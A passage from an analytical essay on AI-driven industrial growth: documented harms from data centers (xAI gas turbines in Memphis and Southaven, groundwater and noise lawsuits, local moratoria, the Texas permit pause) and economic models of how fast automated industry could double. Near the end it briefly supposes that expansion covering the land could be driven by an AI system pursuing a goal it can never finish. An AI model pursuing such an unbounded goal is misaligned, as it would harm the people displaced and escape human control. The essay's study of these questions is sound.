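The sunlight calculation describes an economy that can already collect energy throughout the solar system. Giving up one part in 2.2 billion is a small sacrifice only if industry can use the rest, which today's industry can't. While industry is confined to the Earth, sparing people could mean giving up a much larger share of what it can reach.

Delay would also be a larger loss when measured against industrial growth. If industry doubled every year but started a month late, it would stay about 6 percent smaller than if it had started on time, for as long as that growth lasted. A patient owner with billions of years ahead could ignore this, but a firm trying to keep up with its rivals might not.

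Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrialization a much more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He says his estimate of a month depends heavily on how AI-driven growth unfolds. If industry took decades to move into space, its operators would have to keep leaving room for people that whole time.

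## The view that the harm is ordinary industrial harm, already seen around data centers

Environmental-justice groups, which campaign against pollution in poor and minority neighborhoods, think that AI companies are already failing to leave people the resources they need, and that governments help the companies by granting tax breaks and waiving permits. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that Rania Masri, co-director of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, objects to hearing that data centers are inevitable and that communities must sacrifice their water, land and health to them. *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* (Rushing, 2026), an article for the legal nonprofit Earthjustice, describes a Mississippi pastor who decided to fight an AI company's power plant after learning that it was running in his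 community without federal air permits.

Some critics add that talk of superintelligence distracts from this kind of harm. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that the harms of AI come from what companies are doing now, and that the letter focused on hypothetical harms instead. Their examples included exploited workers and synthetic media, but the argument applies equally well to exhaust from a power plant.

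Both this view and the fear of AI-run industry concern harm done without hostility. A company that runs turbines beside a neighborhood has nothing against the neighbors. The two views disagree about who displaces people and what would stop it. If companies and lax regulators are responsible, enforcing ordinary pollution law might be enough.

There is little sign that fears about superintelligence are distracting people from data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centers until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Two months later, a Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans disapproved of data centers being built in their communities (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026).

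### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer in the south of the city. The site is in an industrial park near factories, an existing gas-fired plant and several mostly Black neighborhoods. xAI soon began running gas turbines there without a permit, under an exemption that lasted 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. xAI pointed to the millions it paid in local taxes, the hundreds of jobs it created and the $80 million water recycling plant it was building.

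The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the civil-rights organization NAACP, counted as many as 35 turbines. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15, with pollution controls. According to PC Press' *xAI dobio dozvole za 15 generatora prirodnog gasa*, a Serbian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the 15 turbines can generate 247 megawatts and are permitted to emit 87 tons a year of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The company keeps its own emissions records. It removed the other 20 turbines.

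There is little evidence about the air quality. The city hired a contractor to test the air in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured. SELC objected that the contractor hadn't measured ozone, had put equipment against or close to buildings, and had tested on days when the wind blew xAI's exhaust away from the two nearest sites. SELC is a party to the dispute, but its objections are specific, and the one about the wind is serious because results from those days show little about other days. SELC also says that people near the site already faced four times the average national cancer risk. xAI can't have caused that earlier risk, but it is a reason to be careful about adding more pollution. Measuring xAI's share of the pollution would have required monitors upwind and downwind, preferably from before the turbines started.

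For its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator accepted that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers, which made them "temporary" and "mobile". The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Nobody has published measurements of the plant's actual emissions.

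Per megawatt, the Southaven estimate for nitrogen oxides is about ten times the limit in the Memphis permit (3.4 tons against 0.35), while the figures for formaldehyde are almost the same. The comparison is rough because the Memphis figures are legal limits and the Southaven figures come from a lawsuit. Still, it suggests that a permit can greatly reduce the pollution that forms smog while doing much less to reduce formaldehyde, a carcinogen.

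The company kept adding turbines and had 69 by October. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the data center supported military operations, and that the federal government could end a private suit under a law that a federal agency enforces. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case on October 19. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state governments chose not to enforce the act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* adds that she did not consider the national-security concerns relevant.

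On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's own motion, ruling that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. That removes the company's main excuse for having no permits, but she had yet to decide whether to order the turbines off. Mississippi had let some of them run five months past the usual twelve. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Residents have won every major ruling, but the turbines are still running. If the judge never orders them off, the company may get most of the use it wanted from them before any permit takes effect.

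### Water taken and water spoiled

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. Each liter that evaporates carries off about 2.4 million joules, so a 100-megawatt data center cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 3.6 million liters a day. Mondaq, in a survey of lawsuits over data centers, says a large one uses roughly 2 million liters a day.

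Two of the best-known fights over how much water data centers use were in South America, both against Google. In 2020 Google won environmental approval for a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, that could have drawn 169 liters of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million liters a day. The region was in a long drought, and residents campaigned against the project. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval and required Google to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would start over with an air-cooled design.

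In Uruguay, Google planned a data center that would have used 7.6 million liters of water a day. The figure became public only after a researcher went to court for it. In 2023 a drought left Montevideo with salty tap water, and protesters objected to the plan. Google switched to air cooling there too, and the government approved the project in 2024. In both countries, residents got the design changed but did not prevent construction.

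Some claims about water have been wrong. Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* overstated the Cerrillos project's water use relative to that of local people by a factor of about a thousand because of a unit error, which she later corrected. Data centers' direct water use is also small nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters in 2023. The country's golf courses use about thirty times as much, and its irrigated farms withdraw more than two thousand times as much. Generating the data centers' electricity consumed about twelve times as much water as cooling them, but even the combined total is small compared with farming.

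These comparisons are evidence against the claim that data centers are draining the country, but they don't apply to a town whose aquifer is already falling. A data center using 2 million liters a day takes about as much water as 120 hectares of irrigated crops, assuming 6,000 cubic meters per hectare a year. Its neighbors may have as much water as before if it replaces a farm of that size, but they have less if the existing farms keep drawing water too.

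Closed-loop cooling loses very little water to evaporation because the water or other liquid circulates through sealed pipes and gives up its heat to the outside air. But its fans and chillers usually need more electricity than evaporative cooling does, especially in hot weather. Where gas turbines next door supply that electricity, saving water would mean burning more gas near the same people.

Most American lawsuits about water concern pollution rather than quantity. In September 2026 four families in Newton County, Georgia, sued Meta over a data center where work began in 2018. They allege that clearing, blasting and digging disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt. *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (Jackson and Hansen, 2026) describes the routine of one couple, Beverly and Jeff Morris, who bought their house in 2016. They fill a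 55-gallon tank at a neighbor's home every morning for their horses, keep jugs around the house for drinking and cooking, and flush a muddy filter every two days.

Meta calls the suit baseless. It says the site gets all its water from a local utility, and that a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' land. The source of the site's water doesn't answer the allegation, which is about construction rather than water use. The direction of the groundwater is more relevant, since sediment would have trouble traveling against the flow. But vibration from blasting might loosen sediment already around a well, whichever way the water moves. Tests of the wells from before 2018 would help a great deal, if anyone has them. The timing fits the families' account but can't prove it, and the case is too new to have reached a jury.

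If their account is right, the Morrises still own their land but have lost the water that made it easy to live on, which is displacement on a small scale. According to the complaint, Meta pays the four counties behind the industrial park up to $5 million a year. That money could cover many water deliveries, but the counties don't have to spend it on the people whose wells went bad.

Oregon residents with contaminated drinking water alleged that a data center's wastewater had added to nitrate in the groundwater. Evaporative cooling concentrates any nitrate already in the water without creating more, and operators periodically flush the concentrated water out of the system. A federal court has given preliminary approval to a settlement, reportedly worth $20.5 million, to improve access to clean water. Because the parties settled, no court has decided how much of the nitrate came from the data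 center.

### Noise, and projects nobody had described

Mondaq also reports a proposed class action with more than 10,000 members over a gas plant that serves a data center. Residents complain of loud, persistent, low-frequency noise and vibration. Their claims rest partly on nuisance law, which lets people sue a neighbor who unreasonably interferes with the use of their property. Similar suits are under way around the country. Mondaq notes that gas plants have always caused such complaints and that better design or greater distance can reduce the noise. This supports the claim that the harm is ordinary. It also means that operators could prevent much of the harm by choosing different sites or equipment, and that some did not.

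Opponents of other projects sued before construction began. Pine Island, a small town in Minnesota, approved an environmental study that called a project a "technology center" and "light industrial development". The city said it couldn't be more specific because the project had no user. The user turned out to be Google. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit, sued in October 2025. On May 22, 2026, weeks before construction was due to start, a judge halted it and found that the nonprofit was likely to succeed, according to FOX 9's *Pine Island Google data center construction halted by court*. A lawyer for the nonprofit said the site could need up to 2,700 megawatts, more than the state's largest power plant can produce.

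The developer estimated that delay would cost it about $5 million or more. Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota* values the project at $1 billion, so $5 million is half a percent of its value, though the estimate may leave out what Google loses by waiting. The parties settled in October. Google and the developer must now give the state's pollution agency a detailed analysis of water, energy, noise and light. MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026) reports that they can't build until the city and the agency both approve a plan to reduce the project's effects. The city's earlier approvals remain in force, so the residents have won information and a delay, and perhaps a better project.

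The same nonprofit won a case in the Minnesota Court of Appeals over a data center in Faribault. The court sent the environmental review back to the city because it left questions about air, noise and greenhouse gases unanswered. The developer said it would supply more definite information and continue with the project, according to CBS News' *Development of data center in Faribault slowed by Minnesota Court of Appeals*. Elsewhere, a court struck down three rezonings because the county had advertised proposed ordinances that residents couldn't yet read. Rulings like these protect the right to know what a company plans and to object in time, but a well-organized developer can satisfy them and still build.

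### The pause in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, who had spent years attracting data centers to Texas, told regulators to stop connecting new ones to the grid until they had audited every project. The audit covered power, water, financing, ownership and effects on neighbors. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), companies had asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, for 474 gigawatts, and about 90 percent of the requests were for data centers. The total was more than five times ERCOT's record demand. Much of it was unlikely to appear, as the chairman of the utility commission had already said, and companies often file duplicate requests.

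The order might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or data centers that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Abbott partly closed these gaps in September by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers. But the Houston Chronicle reviewed 14 projects and found that construction had continued at at least six, according to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers used other permits that were still valid, and some had no active permit. The operators said they had followed the regulator's orders.

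Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called the audit a ploy to save his campaign. Ten days later his office told the regulator to start issuing permits again. The first one seems to have gone to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). ERCOT had finished collecting information, but its reports were not due until December 10, so the state resumed approvals before the public could read the findings the pause was meant to produce.

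Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium after she takes office in January. She can probably order one herself, but she doubts she can stop projects already approved, according to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* in Energy News Beat. Ending tax breaks and giving towns a say would require legislation, and Republicans still control the Senate, though they may cooperate. A Senate bill with rules on cooling, water reporting and tax breaks has 15 joint authors, nearly half the chamber even without its main sponsor.

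The local benefits are real but uneven. In Abilene, where Oracle has received six of eight planned buildings, sales tax revenue in the months to May was 34 percent higher than a year earlier. Oracle representatives promised the city 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year, but the Texas Tribune put the number of staff needed to run the campus at about 100. Kern, who reports these figures, initially suspected that West Texas was about the best place in the country to build without bothering anyone, and says this proved only partly right.

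### How much the bans have stopped

U.S. local governments adopted 80 moratoria, or temporary bans, on data centers in June 2026 alone, compared with 59 in all of 2025, according to a tracker that Mondaq cites. Counts differ widely. The National League of Cities lists at least 76 local governments that have tried or adopted restrictions, only three of them with permanent bans, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the industry's growth, uses a figure of more than 300 local moratoria. The League says its list is incomplete, which may explain much of the gap.

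Voters have been even more one-sided than councils. By November 4, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). In July, New York imposed the first statewide pause, which covers only the largest projects and lasts about a year.

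It is much less clear how many data centers all this has prevented. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition and sells reports on it, counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*. But that count gives a six-month delay the same weight as a cancellation. SemiAnalysis checked projects individually and found that the local moratoria would probably delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three total about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with about 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas and 38 gigawatts due to open nationwide in 2027. The estimate leaves out the Texas permit pause.

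Both firms could be roughly right, because they measure different things. Data Center Watch includes lawsuits and zoning refusals, which can block a project where there is no moratorium. Moratoria often don't cover the project's site, start after the permit is issued, or expire before the developer needs any approval. Memphis, for example, rejected an 18-month pause on a tied vote and adopted a 135-day one. Boise banned very large data centers when no one had applied to build one. A ban like Boise's won't show up in a count of delayed projects, though it may still matter if it keeps developers from applying.

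Some of the blocked projects will also go elsewhere. Two North Carolina legislators who oppose moratoria argue for accepting data centers on the grounds that Virginia or another country will build whatever their state refuses. If they are right, local victories may not reduce total harm, since developers may end up in places with fewer lawyers or a greater need for tax revenue. But a company can't easily move every project, because power and grid connections are scarce, and each refusal removes a site that it presumably preferred.

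### What gave residents their power

Residents have done best when a company needed permission. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for one of Oracle's projects, and the company issued a formal notice to protect itself financially against delay or cancellation. Google halted work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Refusing permission is a stronger remedy than damages, because a rich company can pay damages and keep operating. But it depends on officials who answer to the residents, or on courts that can overrule officials who don't.

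Local governments have only the powers that higher governments leave them. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to adopt one and threatened legal action. In Southaven, the state agreed with the company and the federal government tried to end the case. The residents could continue only because an earlier Congress had given private citizens the right to sue and a judge upheld that right.

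Property rights give people some protection even when most of their community doesn't support them. The Georgia families can sue without persuading their county to side with them, and the county's development authority is one of the defendants. But they have to prove what muddied their wells, against a company that can pay for its own studies. A tenant with the same brown water would have a weaker claim, and people who breathe polluted air own nothing that the exhaust has visibly damaged. Water rights mattered less in these disputes than environmental permits did, and residents in Chile won because a court reviewed an approval.

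All of these protections depend on companies obeying courts and governments needing their citizens. It is reasonable to assume both in the case of Google in Minnesota. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes what happens if those conditions stop holding, and there has been early evidence on both sides since 2023. Voters angry about data centers helped to remove the governor of Texas. But the Justice Department was willing to set aside a neighborhood's pollution claim because the military used the company's AI, and the claim would have been set aside if the judge had agreed.

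The record of existing data centers can't show whether a far larger industry would leave people enough to live on. Moving a power plant or changing its cooling can solve a dispute between neighbors. But if automated industry grew until its total demand for land or its total waste heat became the problem, there might be no better site to move it to, and a town that refused to host it would still be affected by the change in climate.

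## How fast automated industry could grow

If a country built twice as many factories without adding workers, many of them would stand idle. Companies can order more lathes and trucks, but they can't manufacture the machinists and drivers to operate them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organization Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.

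Robots that could mine, build and machine parts would themselves be manufactured, so industry could put most of its output into its own expansion. Binder thinks robots mainly lack good control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so machines can do skilled work when someone skilled operates them. An AI system that could do every remote job could probably operate such machines too. But people used manipulators mostly where nobody could be present in person, which suggests that the manipulators were slower or clumsier than hands.

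### An economy of mills and machine shops

Suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine shops, and both use the same kind of machine. A machine in a mill produces 4 tons of steel a year. A machine in a shop builds 2 new machines a year, and each new machine takes 4 tons of steel. With 150 machines, the best split is 100 in mills and 50 in shops. The mills make 400 tons of steel, and the shops turn all of it into 100 new machines. If a tenth of the old machines wear out each year, the net gain is 85, or about 57 percent of the original 150. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.57 years, or about 1.2 years. (This formula is for growth that compounds continuously. The earlier one, with ln(1 + g), is for growth counted once a year.)

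The economy grows more slowly with other splits. With 140 machines in mills and 10 in shops, it makes plenty of steel but only 20 machines a year, 15 of which replace worn-out ones. If people consume half of the net gain, growth halves.

Each machine also needs an operator. If the operators are people and their number grows by 1 percent a year, output can't grow much faster than that for long. If they are robots that each take a tenth as much steel and shop time to build as a machine, and wear out at the same rate as machines, the economy can still grow by about 51 percent a year.

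Real economies have hundreds of industries that buy from one another. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy could sustain. If *x* lists every industry's yearly output, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + λ*Kx*.

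*A* holds the materials and services that industries use up, *D* the equipment they need to replace, and *K* the equipment and buildings they must have for each unit of yearly output. Nothing is left for consumption. The von Neumann growth rate is the λ for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output positive.

### What the American tables imply

Binder applied this method to data on 398 American industries in the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumed that robots and computers replace every worker and that nothing else about production changes. In the table, "around the clock" means the staffing a country might use in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

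| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Free labor, plants run around the clock | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Same hours, with the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Same, but robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Central labor costs, costlier mining and energy, construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
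| Solar power with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs, no delays | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries, projected 2035 costs, no delays | 0.49 | 1.4 years |

These maximum rates assume that people consume nothing. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if people consumed half of the output. Halving the solar rates in the same way gives a doubling time of about three years.

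The cost of robots affects these results less than one might expect. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works day and night at tasks worth $30 an hour, so it earns back its price in about six weeks. He claims that growth wouldn't change significantly if robots and computing cost ten times as much, but his table shows the growth rate falling by more than 40%. Doubling would then take a year and a half, which is still extraordinarily fast.

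The method assumes that each industry's inputs stay in proportion as it grows. Binder notes that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950, and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. That is a good record, but it covers only five fairly ordinary years. Binder's fastest-growing economy would raise machinery from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20 percent, which is far outside anything Leontief tested.

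That reshuffling would also slow growth at first. Today's factories make too few machine tools and too many consumer goods. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then two more to double again. In the meantime, he expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and other physical goods.

He also considers a simpler case, in which investors put a fraction *f* of today's output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If every dollar of yearly output takes *c* dollars of capital, the automated sector matches today's economy after

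*t* = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ*c*/*f*) years.

With λ at 0.6 and *c* at 3, investing 13 percent of output takes about 4.5 years, and investing only 0.1 percent takes about 12.5. A small group of enthusiasts could therefore reach the same point about eight years later, if everyone else kept selling them what they needed at the start.

Industry might also grow faster without new inventions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers what would happen if automated firms dropped offices and other things that only human workers need, built cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revived older methods that used more labor and less machinery. For example, a steel mill from 1947 might suit cheap robots better than a modern mill. He estimates doubling times of four to eight months, but says several of these adjustments are uncertain.

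### Poorer ore and the end of cheap oil

Miners usually dig the best deposits first. Copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today, so miners now crush roughly four times as much rock for each ton of metal. Binder estimates that the equipment needed per ton of copper would rise by 40 percent if the economy doubled in size, and more than threefold if it grew to ten times today's size. A growing machine economy would use much more iron than copper, and at ten times today's size it would need only 40 percent more equipment per ton of iron.

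None of this slows the economy he models by much, because mining accounts for so little of its output. He calculates that realistic increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Even that may overstate the effect, since aluminum can replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is a more serious constraint. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. A stock five times today's would need more oil than remains. Natural gas could support about eight times today's stock and coal a good deal more, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. Protecting the climate would require an automated economy to switch to solar or nuclear power early, so the solar rows of the table deserve more attention than the headline figure of 0.79.

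### A second estimate, and much faster growth later

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates a similar starting speed with a rougher method. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (The paper's note has "billions", which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that output had gone into new factories, the stock of equipment and buildings would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI management could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting this approach, so its agreement with Binder's results is weaker confirmation than it looks.

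They also ask how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six average manual workers would earn $240,000 a year and repay its cost in five months. Accounting for new factories, and for building them quickly, raises the estimate to one or two years, and free AI planning lowers it to about one. At the end of the note, they describe real doubling times as "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is longer than the times they calculated.

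Growth could then speed up, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. As an upper limit, they suggest that machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

Animals are a poor guide to how fast automated industry could grow, because laboratory flies eat food that other organisms have already grown, and they don't smelt metal or make chips. The learning curves are also unreliable. Davidson and Hadshar extend them from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number that a twentieth of the Earth's sunlight could power. Their most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second, which shows that the curves cannot hold over that range. They describe their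 note as rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

### Solar panels that last a year

Binder has a better argument for very fast growth, based on energy. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as building it required. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An industry that put all its energy into making such panels could grow by at most a tenth per day, doubling in about a week. Everything else in the economy also needs energy, so nothing could keep growing faster than that.

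With today's technology, this limit is fairly tight. Binder estimates that in an all-solar version of the American economy, the electricity industry would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, the longest of any industry.

Manufacturers build today's solar panels to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, making panels that durable wastes energy, because they will soon be a tiny share of the total. Binder therefore designed a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, which machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. Its two light-absorbing layers are perovskite, a type of crystal that works at a thickness of half a micrometer. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night. Including storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to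 build it. The power lines account for more of that energy than the panels do.

The factories take energy too, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are too new to have spread that energy over much output. Binder's payback time including factories is 10.4 + 154λ days, where λ is growth per day. Since λ can be at most one divided by the payback time, the limit satisfies

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1,

so λ is about 0.054 and the system doubles in 13 days. Adding the time needed to process materials and build factories makes it 16. Across Binder's four designs, even with up to 12 days of transport at each step, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

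This is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the whole economy might not keep up. Binder says that robots and chips might be harder to make quickly because their supply chains are longer. His design also depends on unproven parts. For example, one of the battery catalysts would have to last a year, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours.

Metals would be a greater problem here than they were for the slower economy. By Binder's figures, covering about a sixth of the world's land would take 884 million tons of copper, or nine-tenths of known reserves, and covering all of it would take more than five billion tons. He writes that copper would not limit growth until most of the land was covered, but that holds only if people find and mine deposits that geologists have only estimated to exist. Nickel would run short once around a quarter of the land was covered,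 unless people mined more from the deep sea or found a substitute. Engineers could probably redesign the system to avoid some of these shortages, though the new design might grow more slowly.

### From today's energy use to all the land

Binder estimates that the world uses 18 terawatts of power and that covering all land with his solar panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts. That increase would take log₂(6,000/18), or about 8.4, doublings. The 6,000 figure is high because it assumes that even Antarctica and Norway are sunny, but an error of a factor of two would change the answer by only one doubling. Growth from the 55 gigawatts that data centers use today would take nearly 17 doublings.

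| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 18 to 6,000 terawatts | From 1 percent of land to all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 years | World energy use in recent decades | 243 years | 193 years |
| 3 years | Solar power, half of output reinvested | 25 years | 20 years |
| 20 months | Binder's economy, half of output reinvested | 14 years | 11 years |
| 1.4 years | Solar power at 2035 costs, all reinvested | 12 years | 9 years |
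| 10.5 months | Binder's economy, all reinvested | 7 years | 6 years |
| 6 months | Existing methods, rearranged for robots | 4 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | Slow end of the minimal solar design | 8 months | 7 months |
| 10 days | Fast end of the minimal solar design | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |

The table counts years from when the economy has already reorganized. If the first two doublings took six years, as Binder expects for electricity, and the rest took between 10.5 months and 1.4 years each, the total would be about 12 to 15 years. That is close to the 14 years between the discovery of the ozone problem and the signing of the Montreal Protocol.

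These numbers illustrate a pace of growth and are not a forecast that industry will cover Antarctica. If the area covered by solar panels doubled every year, panels would still cover only an eighth of all land three years before they covered all of it. Heat from that much energy use, or the loss of cropland, might do serious harm well before then.

### Reasons it might be slower

A shortage of chips could slow this growth. Memory chips are already scarce, and chip factories take a long time to start working properly after they are built. Data centers make up only about half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but that figure relies on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Binder's pessimistic case covers only a factor of ten. If his figures are extended in a straight line, robots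 and computing that cost a hundred times his central estimate would lengthen the doubling time to nearly eight years. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so that slowdown might not last, but Binder acknowledges that he hasn't studied chip supply in detail.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. That would raise energy use to 360 terawatts, which would require covering about 6 percent of all land with his panels. He assumes that a former truck driver can learn whatever task remains, which is doubtful if that task is maintaining chip-making equipment. If people still had to do a third of all tasks, growth would stall at about three times today's output.

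Permits have delayed many of the data centers described earlier, and Binder's faster scenarios assume that automated firms spend no time on regulation. But growth could still be fast with long delays. In his simplified model, an economy that would grow at rate *r* without delays grows at a rate λ that satisfies λe^(λτ) = *r*, where τ is the delay in years. If *r* is 0.79 and every investment has to wait ten years, the economy doubles in a little over four years. To prevent such fast growth, governments would have to refuse permits rather than just delay them. Binder thinks some country would always allow the robots, but whether he is right depends on how strongly competition pushes countries to expand.

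Demand might also limit this growth. In von Neumann's equation, all output goes into making more machines, so the growth rate doesn't depend on consumer demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, a tenfold increase would bring it to 180 terawatts, and generating that much power would take about 3 percent of the land. Ordinary consumption might therefore never lead industry to cover nearly all the land. Expansion on that scale would need another cause, such as an arms race or an AI system with a goal it can never finish.

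Most economists don't expect growth anywhere near this fast. Binder criticizes a widely cited forecast that AI will add about 1 percent to the American economy over a decade, because it essentially assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. He argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is also forecasting that full automation won't happen. That seems right, though the forecast of slow growth may be right too. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* notes that standard growth models predict accelerating growth if machines replace all labor, although other bottlenecks could limit it.

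Another economic objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that falling research productivity would seem to undercut forecasts in which research speeds up further research. The objection does not undercut Binder's doubling time of about a year, because he assumes no research after robots can do the work. It applies much more to Davidson and Hadshar's later acceleration, and to solar films not yet manufactured at scale.

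Robot numbers so far show little sign of an explosion. As of 2025, companies had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and the world's stock of all robots had taken six years to double. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. To go from 100,000 to 20 million in four years, the number of robots would have to double about every six months, whereas solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high. But doubling is easier from a small base, and the stock of robots has grown slowly mostly because demand is weak for machines that can't yet do most manual jobs.

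A reader who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because his tables are good evidence that steel, machinery and ore wouldn't hold growth to a few percent a year, but they don't show whether robots will be able to run a steel mill.

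The most informative test would be whether a group of mines, mills and machine shops could double its own equipment in a year or two with hardly any workers, while making most of its own parts. A robot factory that bought its motors, chips and steel from firms with many human workers would be much weaker evidence. Two such doublings in a row, without a hiring boom among suppliers, would largely settle the question in Binder's favor. If AI systems could do nearly every remote job and the output of machine tools and electrical equipment was still growing by only a few percent a year five or ten years later, he would probably be wrong about the robots, the demand or both.

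## How much waste heat the Earth can shed

Industry heats its surroundings because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. For example, a car burns fuel to get moving, and its brakes, its tires and the air then turn the motion into heat. A little energy is stored in products such as aluminum, which takes a lot of energy to separate from its ore. The Earth can lose the rest only by radiating it into space.

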